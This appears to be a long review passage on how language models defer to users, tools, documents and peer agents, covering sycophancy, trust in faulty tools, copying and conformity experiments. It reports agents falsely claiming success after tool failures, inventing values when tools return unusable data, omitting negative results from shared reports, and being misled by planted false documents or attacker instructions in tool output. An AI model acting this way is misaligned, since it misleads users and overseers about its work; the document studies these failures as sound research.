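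A training experiment could test whether sycophancy comes from overextended deference or from rewards that favour agreement. Researchers could first measure how often a pretrained model agrees with users who are wrong, since some of the habit may come from pretraining. They could then train two copies of the model with rewards based on an answer key, which never rewards agreement with an error. One copy would train only with users who are right, and the other would regularly encounter users who are wrong. If only the first became more likely to agree with mistaken users, overextension alone could produce sycophancy. A third copy could train with the same mix of users as the second but learn from ratings that favour agreement. If it became sycophantic despite regular exposure to mistaken users, the reward would be the cause.

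Explaining a particular commercial model would also require its training records, especially how often users in the training data were wrong and which response the reward favoured when they were. If the reward consistently favoured correction but the model still agrees with similar errors in use, misgeneralization becomes the better explanation. If the reward favoured agreement, adding more mistaken users to the training data would only reinforce the model's tendency to agree with them.

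## When do models trust a tool or document over their own knowledge?

Language models often give up a correct answer when a tool or document contradicts it, especially if the wrong answer looks plausible and comes without an error message. They give more weight to sources the prompt describes as reliable, but mostly accept that description without question. Trusting tools is still a sensible default, because a working tool is usually more accurate than the model alone.

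### Why following a tool is usually right

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without working tools. Six models answered about 53% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory and 94% with genuine search results. On arithmetic problems, they scored about 86% alone and 99.8% with a tool that runs code.

These figures give a rough idea of how often a tool must be wrong before trusting it becomes a mistake. Suppose an agent accepts every result, and a wrong result always produces a wrong answer. The agent would do better with search than with memory until about 44% of the search results were wrong. For the code tool, where the models need less help, the limit would be about 14%. An agent that could spot the wrong results would do better, but it is hard to improve on the average performance of a fixed habit of trusting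 tools.

Training usually gives an agent little practice in spotting wrong tool results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that work on tool use normally assumes the tools are reliable. When so few results are wrong, checking them may not help enough to justify the extra steps, as with a critical learner in a stable environment.

Adding faults to training doesn't necessarily fix this, because the faults may be easy to recognize. In the same study, researchers made tools fail at random while training a model with three billion parameters. The model coped with occasional failures but learned more slowly when 10% of calls failed. Each failure came with a message that the tool was unavailable, so the model got no practice in doubting a result that looked normal.

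### Changing who makes the claim

The experiments by Shapira and colleagues show how much the apparent source of a claim matters. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly alone. Another language model picked the most tempting wrong option, and the researchers added a claim supporting it. They kept the claim the same and changed who made it:

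- the user, who simply believed it
- a friend or another person with no stated expertise
- a professor, researcher or other expert
- a textbook, encyclopedia or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself had called

Every kind of source led models to abandon some correct answers. Experts, reference works and agreeing sources had this effect far more often than users, and the lookup tool was among the most influential. Users had more influence than people with no stated expertise, although neither offered any evidence.

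The models also differed greatly. In a related test, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Half of these suggestions would have fixed a mistake, so Opus 5 also missed good corrections by resisting them.

In another experiment, the prompt said that an independent source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose, which is sensible. Suppose a model thinks the correct option is 80% likely and the suggested one 5% likely. With ten options instead of four, the Bayes' rule factor given earlier for a source with accuracy r becomes

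9r / (1 − r).

This is 81 for a source that is right 90% of the time, so the model should switch, and 9 for a source that is right half the time, so the model should keep its answer. Following the 90% source was therefore often reasonable given the information the model had. But the suggested answer was always wrong, and the model could not find this out because each question stood alone.

### Does it matter whether a tool or a user reports the result?

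Shapira and colleagues also had the user report what the lookup tool had returned, instead of letting the model call the tool. The user's report influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's output did. The basis for the claim seemed to matter more than how it reached the model.

Yang and colleagues found that the source of a false result made little difference for search but a large difference for calculations. Six models adopted false search results about 75% of the time when a tool returned them and 77% when the user supplied them. The models adopted wrong numbers from corrupted code output 40% of the time when a code tool returned them, but only 2% when the user supplied them.

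A model may have been able to reject the user's number so easily because it can often redo a calculation, whereas it can't look up a fact without a tool. But the prompt also told models to use the code tool when they had one, so they may have treated its output as the required answer. The comparison shows that a model that is cautious with information from a user may not be as cautious with its tools.

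### When the user and another source disagree

Shapira and colleagues had the user and another source, such as a professor, each support a different wrong option. They also swapped the options so that neither source benefited from having the more tempting answer. When models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

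A tendency to agree with the user does not easily explain this on its own. The audience test from the previous section is also evidence against that explanation, since users' false beliefs had about as much influence when only an independent grader would see the answer. Models could have produced this result by ignoring the instructions about who would see the answer, so the researchers added a choice between 0.8 points if the user received the reply and 0.4 points regardless. The best choice depended on the audience, and this check, along with direct questions, confirmed that models distinguished the two audiences.

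The audience test is also limited because both versions of the prompt told the model that only factual accuracy counted towards its score. This may have reduced any tendency to please the user, even when the user was watching.

### Removing the parameters behind agreement

The pruning experiment mentioned in the previous section tested whether agreeing with users and learning from other sources depend on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases in which a model had given in to a user. For each parameter w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the model's loss on those responses:

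−w ∂ℓ/∂w.

The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. If a parameter w is 0.2 and the gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.5, setting w to zero should raise the loss by 0.1 and make the response about 10% less likely. The researchers protected the parameters that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining ones to zero.

On new questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 51% to 29%. Removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the model made almost no difference.

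Pruning also greatly reduced the influence of reliable sources. When Llama was initially right and a reliable source gave a wrong answer, the source typically multiplied the odds of that answer by about 660 before pruning and 48 afterwards. When Llama was wrong and the source was right, the factor fell from about 460 to 17. After pruning, the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost their general ability to use context.

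The original factor of 660 looks excessive. On a four-option question, that factor would be right for a source that is correct more than 99% of the time, but the prompts described some of these sources as 90% accurate, which justifies a factor of only 27. A user's wrong answer with no stated support had a factor of about 270.

About a third of the parameters selected for sycophancy were also selected in the search based on reliable sources. Parameters selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy ones by only about 1%, so the shared parameters don't seem to be for answering questions in general. But most of the selected parameters did not match, and both models are small and old, so the result supports only a partly shared mechanism.

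### Good rules applied to unchecked labels

Models give more weight to sources that seem more reliable, which is roughly what the theory of social learning strategies would recommend. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes between presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties say about the source. A professor's title provides presumed credibility, while a stated accuracy of 90% is closer to reputed credibility. Neither lets a model observe the source's track record directly.

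People who copy whoever others admire have the same problem, because prestige is a good guide only if the admirers judged correctly. In McElreath and colleagues' experiment, the students who ran virtual farms had better information because they could see their neighbours' yields. When a model reads that "several independent sources" agree, it can't tell from those words whether the sources are independent.

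Evidence is mixed on whether models copy more when they are uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes earlier work, including *ClashEval* by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024), in which models relied on memory for well-known facts and on retrieved text when they were less confident. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single passage 97–100% of the time when they were uncertain of their own answer and 94–99% of the time when they were certain.

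The arithmetic results of Yang and colleagues fit a related rule, which is to copy when learning alone is difficult. Models accepted 13% of the corrupted results for addition and 57% for logarithms. The rates were almost the same on problems the models could solve without help, so inability to solve the problems alone does not explain the difference.

### Tools that fail without an error message

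Sun and colleagues (2024) showed that models often accepted wrong answers from a deliberately faulty calculator. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested the same weakness in agents working through 24 longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call failed partway through. Some failures produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. In others, the tool returned a normal-looking but wrong result, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list missing an item.

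Agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91% of the time, but a wrong value only 59% of the time. They also reported problems after 27% of calls that had worked. If one result in twenty were silently wrong, only about one in ten of their reports would point to a real error.

Versions of the models that reasoned at length before answering were 9 percentage points less likely to report a problem but 10 points more likely to change their next action. They recovered from failures about as often as the others. Kraishan counted only what agents wrote in their replies, so a reasoning model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would have been recorded as missing it. This may be why the result differs from that of Yang and colleagues, who found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to adopt plausible errors from each of the three tools they tested.

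An agent can also make up a value when a tool returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 1,024 items and eight types of failure. Models never invented a value when the tool's status was "error". When the status was "ok" but the data was empty, outdated, corrupted or otherwise unusable, they invented one up to 45% of the time. The tool had failed in both cases, but the status label strongly affected whether models made up a value.

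Even when an error is visible, models sometimes report success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that six models wrongly claimed success in 23% of responses after a tool call failed. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9%, and a structured "evidence contract" to 0.8%.

### False search results and reports

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of false tool results. They gave 14 models a search engine, a code tool, or another AI agent that summarized documents, and altered the part of each result that contained the answer. Some false search answers had once been true, such as the name of a former officeholder. The table shows the average results for plausible errors.

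| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it on questions they could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Summarizing agent | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| Code tool | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The last column shows most clearly that models trusted the tools too much. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after a false search. On questions that models could answer alone, the rate was about 54% for facts that never change and 56% for those that change quickly, even though a new search result is a good reason to update the name of a chancellor and a much weaker reason to change a fact about the history of spaceflight.

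More capable models did better but still made many of these errors. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49–59% of plausible false answers, and 33–40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Models took plausibility into account somewhat. They accepted 56% of altered calculations that kept the right sign, but only 15% of those that flipped it. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible. Yet in the search test, models adopted an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 13% of the time.

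In this test, searching again couldn't help, because the researchers removed the correct answer from every result. Real searches usually offer other evidence, but models may not use it well. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of the results in an artificial internet with thousands of truthful ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, even though it could run more searches and read other articles. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

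Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted misleading documents in the material available to agents that research a question and write a report. How often agents adopted the false conclusion depended on the document's apparent authority and style, but little on its rank in the results or on whether there were more documents like it. Models that checked these documents separately consistently classified them as misleading, so the agents may have failed to use an ability the models had.

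*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received feedback from a tool with matched agents that received none. Accurate feedback helped a great deal, but agents given persistently misleading feedback did worse than those without a tool. An agent also trusts a tool too much when it obeys instructions that an attacker has placed in the tool's output.

### What helps models catch errors

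A model may notice a tool's error and still adopt it. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, they mentioned some conflict or problem in their reasoning 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, models warned the user about a false result in only 4% of the final answers that contained one.

This may explain why general instructions to be careful have had limited success. Kraishan told two versions of one model to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and detection hardly changed. A short warning did help in the earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues, but those models only had to judge a single output rather than carry out a longer task.

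More specific instructions worked somewhat better in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false search answers from 75% to 68%, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94% to 91%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption only to 70%, but didn't lower accuracy. The same instruction worked better with the code tool, reducing adoption from 40% to 30%.

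Reliability labels had little effect in the same study. When the prompt told models to consider a label that rated a false search result's reliability at 0.10 out of 1, they still adopted the false answer 72% of the time, compared with 74% at a rating of 0.95. The strong response to stated accuracy in multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to an agent reading pages of search results.

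Explicit signals from the tool seem more dependable. An "error" status stopped models from inventing values, and the expiry dates in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues led large models to abandon outdated advice. But a tool can send these signals only if it detects its own failure. Otherwise, the agent needs another way to find the answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* found that filtering out suspicious results helped only when the agent had a reliable alternative.

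## Do language model agents copy one another at the right times?

Language model agents sometimes copy one another at the right times. They exchange more information when they learn they are working on the same problems, as theories of human social learning predict. But two of the strongest models do not turn to others most when they have the least information of their own. Agents that can copy one another also tend to explore less, which can leave a group no better off than agents working alone.

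### An optional message board

Reports in mid-2026 of AI agents messaging one another without instructions prompted Eichhorn and colleagues to run a message-board experiment. Five copies of a model predicted the outputs of hidden functions. They took two hypotheses from work on human social learning. Agents should seek more information from others when they have few observations of their own, if the others have something to offer. Agents should also exchange more information once they discover that they share tasks.

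Each of the five agents had eight functions, and the agents had none, four or all eight in common. Each function took six numbers, only three of which affected the output, and returned one. Depending on the run, an agent could query each function on 4, 8, 16 or 32 inputs. The instructions said only that a shared message board was available and that an agent's score depended on its own functions. They didn't mention other agents or identify which functions, if any, were shared.

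The score for a function was 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error on new inputs. Perfect predictions score 1, and always answering zero scores about 0.5.

The researchers first compared 13 models from five developers, with eight queries per function and all eight functions shared. Four models never posted: GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The table shows the other nine.

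| Model | Messages per run | Score without board | Gain with board (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | 0.315 (0.284 to 0.341) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | 0.113 (0.060 to 0.173) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | 0.104 (0.090 to 0.119) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.582 | 0.023 (0.001 to 0.050) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 0.502 | 0.019 (−0.015 to 0.049) |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.600 | 0.015 (−0.004 to 0.032) |
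| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | 0.012 (0.005 to 0.020) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.583 | 0.000 (−0.030 to 0.027) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | 0.615 | −0.006 (−0.029 to 0.019) |

Models that did better alone tended to post more, but ability doesn't fully explain how much they posted. Opus scored about the same alone as Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet it posted nothing while they posted seven or eight messages per run.

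Only three models gained much. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, equivalent to a fall in mean squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06. Argon gained almost three times as much as Sol but posted about as often, so the number of messages can't explain the difference.

Argon's advantage may have come from planning early. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their queries until it had initial results, and the group then divided up the remaining tests. In a run with the same functions, Astra's agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries, when there was little left to coordinate. In most runs with Fable, agents checked an empty board, worked alone and posted a summary at the end.

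### When agents used the board

Eichhorn and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by varying the query budget and the number of shared functions for five models: Luna, Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra. Luna never posted.

The other four posted more on average when they shared functions, but the overall effect was statistically significant only for Astra. For Sol, the effect depended significantly on the query budget. The increases for Terra and Fable could be due to chance.

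Sol's messages suggest how the effect arises. With 16 queries per function, its agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading a peer's message, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted 7.7 when they shared no functions and 31.8 when they shared all eight. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent replied that its values did not match a peer's and never posted again. A selective learner should behave this way, since data about a function it doesn't share is useless to it.

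The results fit the hypothesis about scarce observations less well. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, as predicted, but Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries. Posting was lowest with 32 queries, which fits the hypothesis, and one Sol agent thought 32 would probably be enough, according to its reasoning summary. But the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why Sol and Astra posted less with 4 queries than with 8.

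One possible reason is that a smaller budget also leaves an agent's peers with less to share. In the threshold rule, a smaller budget lowers the reliability of both the learner and its sources, so the benefit of deferring does not necessarily increase. But five agents with four queries each could still have pooled 20 observations of a shared function, more than a single agent could collect with a budget of 16. Sol and Astra, however, gained little at the four-query budget. In the conversations the researchers inspected, agents mostly asked for general advice and described their own methods. They rarely noticed that they shared functions or asked for particular data, so they probably missed a chance to pool their observations.

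The theory is about when learners use information from others, so reading tests it more directly than posting does. When all functions were shared, 46% of Sol agents with four queries read a peer's message, compared with 80% of those with 16 and 46% of those with 32. For Fable, the share fell from 30% with four queries to 4% with eight and zero with more. Fable's reading therefore fits the prediction better than Sol's, but Fable agents gained almost nothing from the board. The researchers recorded what agents read but not whether they used it.

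The researchers then replaced the board with a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. It contained a request from a fictitious "Agent 006" for data. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries, and wrote more when they shared functions. All four models that wrote anything wrote less with 32 queries. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 saw the request and none replied. Some Fable agents declined to share, in some cases because the request might be untrustworthy. No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, so the agents that wrote messages were responding to the request.

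### Copying under one token budget

In the message-board experiment, agents had no reason to leave the exploring to others, because unused queries were worth nothing. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied agents that had to give something up to explore. In each round, an agent could search privately, observe a peer or skip learning before acting. Learning and acting used the same allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Agents earned reward only for their own actions.

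Jha and colleagues distinguish efficient social learning, which achieves more per token, from effective social learning, which achieves more than independent learners do at the same total cost. They measure the second with

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C),

where J(C) is the average performance of a population's agents once the population has used C tokens. The total includes the tokens that an agent spent discovering something others later copied. The two populations have the same number of agents, so neither has an advantage from searching in parallel.

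Comparing accuracy per token and comparing accuracy after the same number of tokens can give different results. Suppose independent learners reach 60% accuracy after 10 million tokens and 63% after 20 million, while a social population reaches 60% after 10 million and stops. The social population's accuracy per token is almost twice as high, but at 10 million tokens the two populations are equally accurate. The social population saved tokens by stopping early, which the independent learners could also have done.

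### Good copies and a narrower search

The first experiments used a bandit problem with 25 options, whose average payoffs stayed fixed. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, each with 4,096 tokens per round. Observing a peer revealed its last choice and payoff. The design followed the 2010 copying tournament, except that observing used tokens instead of a whole turn.

A simple algorithm showed that agents could earn more reward by learning from peers. The solo version adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of options it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total. The social version first uses a similar rule to choose between learning from a peer and relying on itself. It earned about 26 more units of reward than the solo version over the 100 rounds.

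Three fairly small language models did not clearly benefit from observing peers. The table compares agents that could observe peers with agents of the same model that could not, and includes standard errors where available.

| Model | Reward per token | Total reward | Reward per round at matched cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −30% ± 13 | +1.5% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −42% ± 12 | +4.0% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
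| GPT-OSS-20B | −52% ± 8 | −20.7% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

Only GPT-OSS's 52% drop in reward per token is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The drops for Qwen and Ministral could be due to chance. They come mostly from these models using more tokens, since both earned about as much reward as before.

When GPT-OSS agents used a copied option and had also found options of their own, the copied one had the higher average payoff 93% of the time. Like the tournament's copiers, they benefited from seeing options that others had already filtered.

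The trouble was that GPT-OSS populations then tried far fewer options. As in the tournament, the average payoffs came from an exponential distribution. With a mean of 1, the best of n options is worth, on average,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

If we ignore the noise in individual payoffs, an agent that has tried three of the 25 options alone can expect the best of them to be worth about 1.8. If its group has tried ten, copying the best of those raises this to 2.9. But the best of all 25 is worth 3.8, and a group that stops at ten will usually miss it. Copying therefore helps the individual, even if it leaves everyone with a mediocre option.

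Deciding whom to copy also used up tokens. Qwen agents that could observe peers managed to choose an option in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents. Agents earned nothing in rounds where they made no choice.

Jha and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem, and applied both to solo agents too so that the comparison was fair. One remedy reserved half of the tokens for choosing an option. With it, the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents made a choice rose by about 20 percentage points. The other blocked observation in a random 15% of an agent's rounds and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS's social agents then used a wider variety of options.

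Neither remedy made social learners reliably better than solo learners. Forced exploration helped Ministral's solo agents more than its social ones, perhaps partly because the social agents more often failed to finish their turn. Giving agents more discoveries or enough tokens to act therefore seems insufficient. They also have to judge when a peer's option is good enough to stop searching.

A narrower search did not always reduce rewards. In another bandit with an effectively unlimited number of options, all three models discovered fewer options on their own when they could observe peers. GPT-OSS's social agents still earned an estimated 0.82 more per round than its solo agents when payoffs stayed fixed. The difference fell to 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, and to −0.03 when they changed every 10. Rogers's model also predicts that copying helps less in a changing environment,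 but the 0.82 estimate has a standard error of 0.47, so these results are only weak evidence for that prediction.

### Copying and revising skill files

People often improve what they copy, but agents can't improve an option in a bandit. Jha and colleagues therefore let agents exchange skill files, which are written instructions that a model reads before doing a task. The task was to write answers that met several constraints that software could check. Populations of five agents started with the same file and had 49 rounds to revise it, test it or copy a peer's version.

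GPT-OSS-120B observed peers in 36% of rounds, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so in only 8%, mostly early on. GPT-OSS-120B used about a third fewer tokens for learning than its solo counterpart but was no more accurate. Part of this saving came from the experimental design, which required agents to test each new revision on 100 examples but did not require them to test copied files. GLM-5.3-Flash was on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than its solo counterpart during learning, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end.

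At matched cost, the social populations were ahead by 0.14 points for GPT-OSS and 0.98 points for GLM, and neither difference was statistically significant.

GLM's pattern suggested early copying might be especially useful, so the researchers controlled the timing. Every agent had to observe a peer exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM agents that spread out their observations finished 2.4 points more accurate than those that observed early, a significant difference, and 3.0 points more accurate than solo agents. The difference for GPT-OSS was in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance.

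One likely reason is that peers had little worth copying early on. About a fifth of the files that GLM agents copied in the early condition were identical to the file every agent started with, compared with 4% when observations were spread out. GLM's preference for observing early was therefore probably not the best timing, although agents free to choose may have waited for a promising file. These comparisons hold the number of observations constant but not the number of tokens, so they don't show an advantage when token use is equal.

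When the agents copied seemed to matter more than which peer they copied. Both models mostly observed the peers at the top of the list, whose files scored no better than the others. The order never changed, so it is unclear whether the agents preferred those peers or just those positions. The researchers also tested simple rules that decided when to copy and from whom. These rules used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than a standard method of solo search, and their final accuracy was within about one point of that method's. A rule that learned which peers to copy had no clear advantage over choosing at random. Copying had already made the peers' files so similar that the choice may have made little difference.

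### Fewer independent discoveries

Agents did build on one another's work. By the end, 83% of the files in use by GPT-OSS agents, and 57% of those in use by GLM agents, had at some point been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. Boyd and Richerson expected this kind of improvement to make copying valuable for a whole population.

But almost all of the social populations' work started from the same few ideas. Jha and colleagues traced each file back to the first revision of the original. The five final files came from about five separate first revisions among solo agents, but in social populations they came from an average of 2.3 for GLM and only one for GPT-OSS.

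This is the same tension between copying and discovery as in Rogers's model, though the mechanism is a little different. Rogers's copiers end up with outdated information. In the bandit with fixed payoffs, a good option stays good, and the loss comes from nobody trying the better options.

The message-board experiment largely avoids the tension. Its agents shared observations, which each agent could add to its own, whereas a copied choice usually replaces the learner's own choice. Each agent also had its own queries to use, whatever its peers did. Argon's agents used their messages to avoid repeating one another's tests, so communication made their exploration more varied.

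Agents that reason more can explore fewer ideas as a group. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 40 agents search for a hidden answer by testing hypotheses and sharing the results. When GPT-6 Luna reasoned more, its agents herded onto the most informative lines of search. The average number of different hypotheses they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in a software-debugging task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in a physics task. Individual agents were at least as likely to find the answer as when they reasoned less, so it would be easy to miss this loss of variety by evaluating them one at a time.

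It is less clear how much harm the loss of variety does. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents to find formulas that fitted data. Independent agents produced a median of 8.5 different formulas per problem. The median fell to 7 when all the agents could read one another, 5 when messages went through a central agent, and 2 when each agent read only its neighbour in a ring. Only the ring did clearly worse than independent agents, and the typical difference was small. A later analysis found no consistent link between producing fewer formulas and getting a worse result.

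Communication can also improve results for the same number of tokens. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of identical Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on unfamiliar puzzle games. A team of five solved 8.0% of games, while 2.2% were solved by at least one of five independent agents. Matching the team's rate took 33 independent agents and nearly five times as many tokens. In one game, the team succeeded 65% of the time, although a single agent had failed in all 64 attempts.

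These agents' instructions addressed the tension directly. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start, adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then keep some variation of its own. The agents also shared a goal, so they had less reason than the agents in the bandit task to leave exploration to others.

In the same study, one group narrowed its search and still made progress. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to build the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits accurately. Once one found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then worked on different parts of it, and the final version combined the leading program with a branch that had fallen behind. It was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent attempts.

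The advantage depended on the conditions. When each agent had a fifth of the usual number of moves, teams did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves. On computer tasks where agents could not reliably compare partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues conclude that teams need enough time to explore and a clear measure of progress. The critical social learner depends on much the same conditions.

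### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Theories of social learning usually assume that people who learn alone will try different things, but copies of one model may not. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B play a game from an earlier experiment with people. Players search a grid for the point with the highest payoff, and each can see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. In 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid, so the group usually started with information about one point instead of as many as sixteen. Adding a sentence that told agents to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

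The agents also copied more than people did, and less selectively. They moved close to a neighbour's previous choice 77% of the time, or 86% with random starts, compared with 54% for people. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.69 among people, but 0.25 among the agents, or 0.42 with random starts. The people had searched different grids, so the comparison is rough.

Agents could copy often and still do well. Two search algorithms copied about 75% of the time and ended up just as close together as the language models, but their copying was strongly associated with earning more. They found a nearly perfect point in over 90% of games, while the default language model agents did so in 25–54%, depending on the difficulty.

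Mixing different models would make a group more varied, but the variety may not last if the agents communicate much. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) found that agents' solutions became about a quarter more alike after one round of reading each other's complete answers. The exchange tended to help teams of identical models slightly and hurt mixed teams. The experiments used older models and few repetitions, so current models may behave differently.

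Tokens are an imperfect stand-in for the dangers of learning alone in nature. An agent that reasons at length about whom to copy can also use more computation than copying saves, as Qwen did. Whether copying saves computation depends on the designer's choices, such as whether an agent has to test a copied file.

The peers in the two main experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, so agents had to judge whether information was relevant but hardly ever whether it was honest. Even without deception, agents may leave out useful information. When the agents studied by Zheng and colleagues could choose what to report, they often omitted results, especially negative ones that would have saved others from testing the same wrong hypothesis.

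People and language models may also behave similarly for different reasons. People may copy selectively because it has worked for them, while a language model might ask for help when it is short of data only because people do so in its training text. If so, the model could also ask for help in situations where doing so has never been useful to an AI system.

Finally, the hidden functions, the skill-file task and the payoffs in the main bandit never changed during a run, and nothing passed from one run to the next. The experiments therefore mainly test when agents start copying, whereas learned deference misgeneralizes when they fail to stop. The bandit with changing payoffs comes closest to testing whether agents stop, but Jha and colleagues compared average rewards there, which don't show how long agents kept using a copied option after it became a bad one.

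## How do groups of AI agents settle on a wrong answer or convention?

Groups of AI agents can settle on a wrong answer or an arbitrary convention because each agent copies what others have chosen and then becomes an example for the next. In laboratory experiments, agents often follow the majority more strongly than its size alone would predict, which can keep a group on an option its members would seldom choose if all options had started with equal support. Agents that used a public wiki in June 2026 copied each option roughly in proportion to how common it was in what they could see, so early writers had a lasting influence.

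### How strongly agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied choices in which neither option was better. Each agent in a group supported one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose one to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps.

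Let d be an opinion's share of the group minus the other opinion's share, so d = 0.2 when the group is split 60 to 40. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the opinion was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βd)].

The function tanh follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", sets its steepness. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random. In an almost evenly split group, β = 1 amounts to proportional copying, and higher values give a conformist bias. With β = 2, agents choose an opinion with 60% support 69% of the time, compared with 65% under the strongest conformity in the three-person model described earlier.

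A group can agree completely only if hardly anyone dissents by chance. When β = 2, an agent that sees unanimous support for one opinion still chooses the other about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 will therefore usually contain about one dissenter, and a group of 1,000 about 18. The expected number of dissenters among N agents falls below about one when

β > ½ ln N,

which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

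Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force got weaker as the group grew. Llama 3 70B could agree quickly in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of up to 80 and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never fully agreed in groups of 50. Models that did better on a general knowledge test tended to have a higher limit. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

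AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a summary of the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, compares these limits with the 150–200 people with whom a person can socialize without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from research on relationships, not from people doing the same task.

### When the majority is wrong

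Agreeing on "k" or "z" is harmless, but agents also follow majorities that are plainly wrong. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments for models that can interpret images. A model had to say, for example, which of two lines or colours matched a sample. The prompt listed the answers of up to ten other participants, usually all wrong.

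Models that answered almost perfectly on their own often gave the wrong answer after seeing lists of wrong answers. In people, conformity levels off after about three or four wrong answers, at an error rate of 30–40%. A few large models also levelled off, but most kept conforming more as the list grew, and some eventually gave the wrong answer almost every time.

Disagreement among the listed answers greatly reduced conformity. In tests with Qwen2.5 32B, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were. A single honest agent might therefore protect a small group, as long as it speaks before the others have all agreed.

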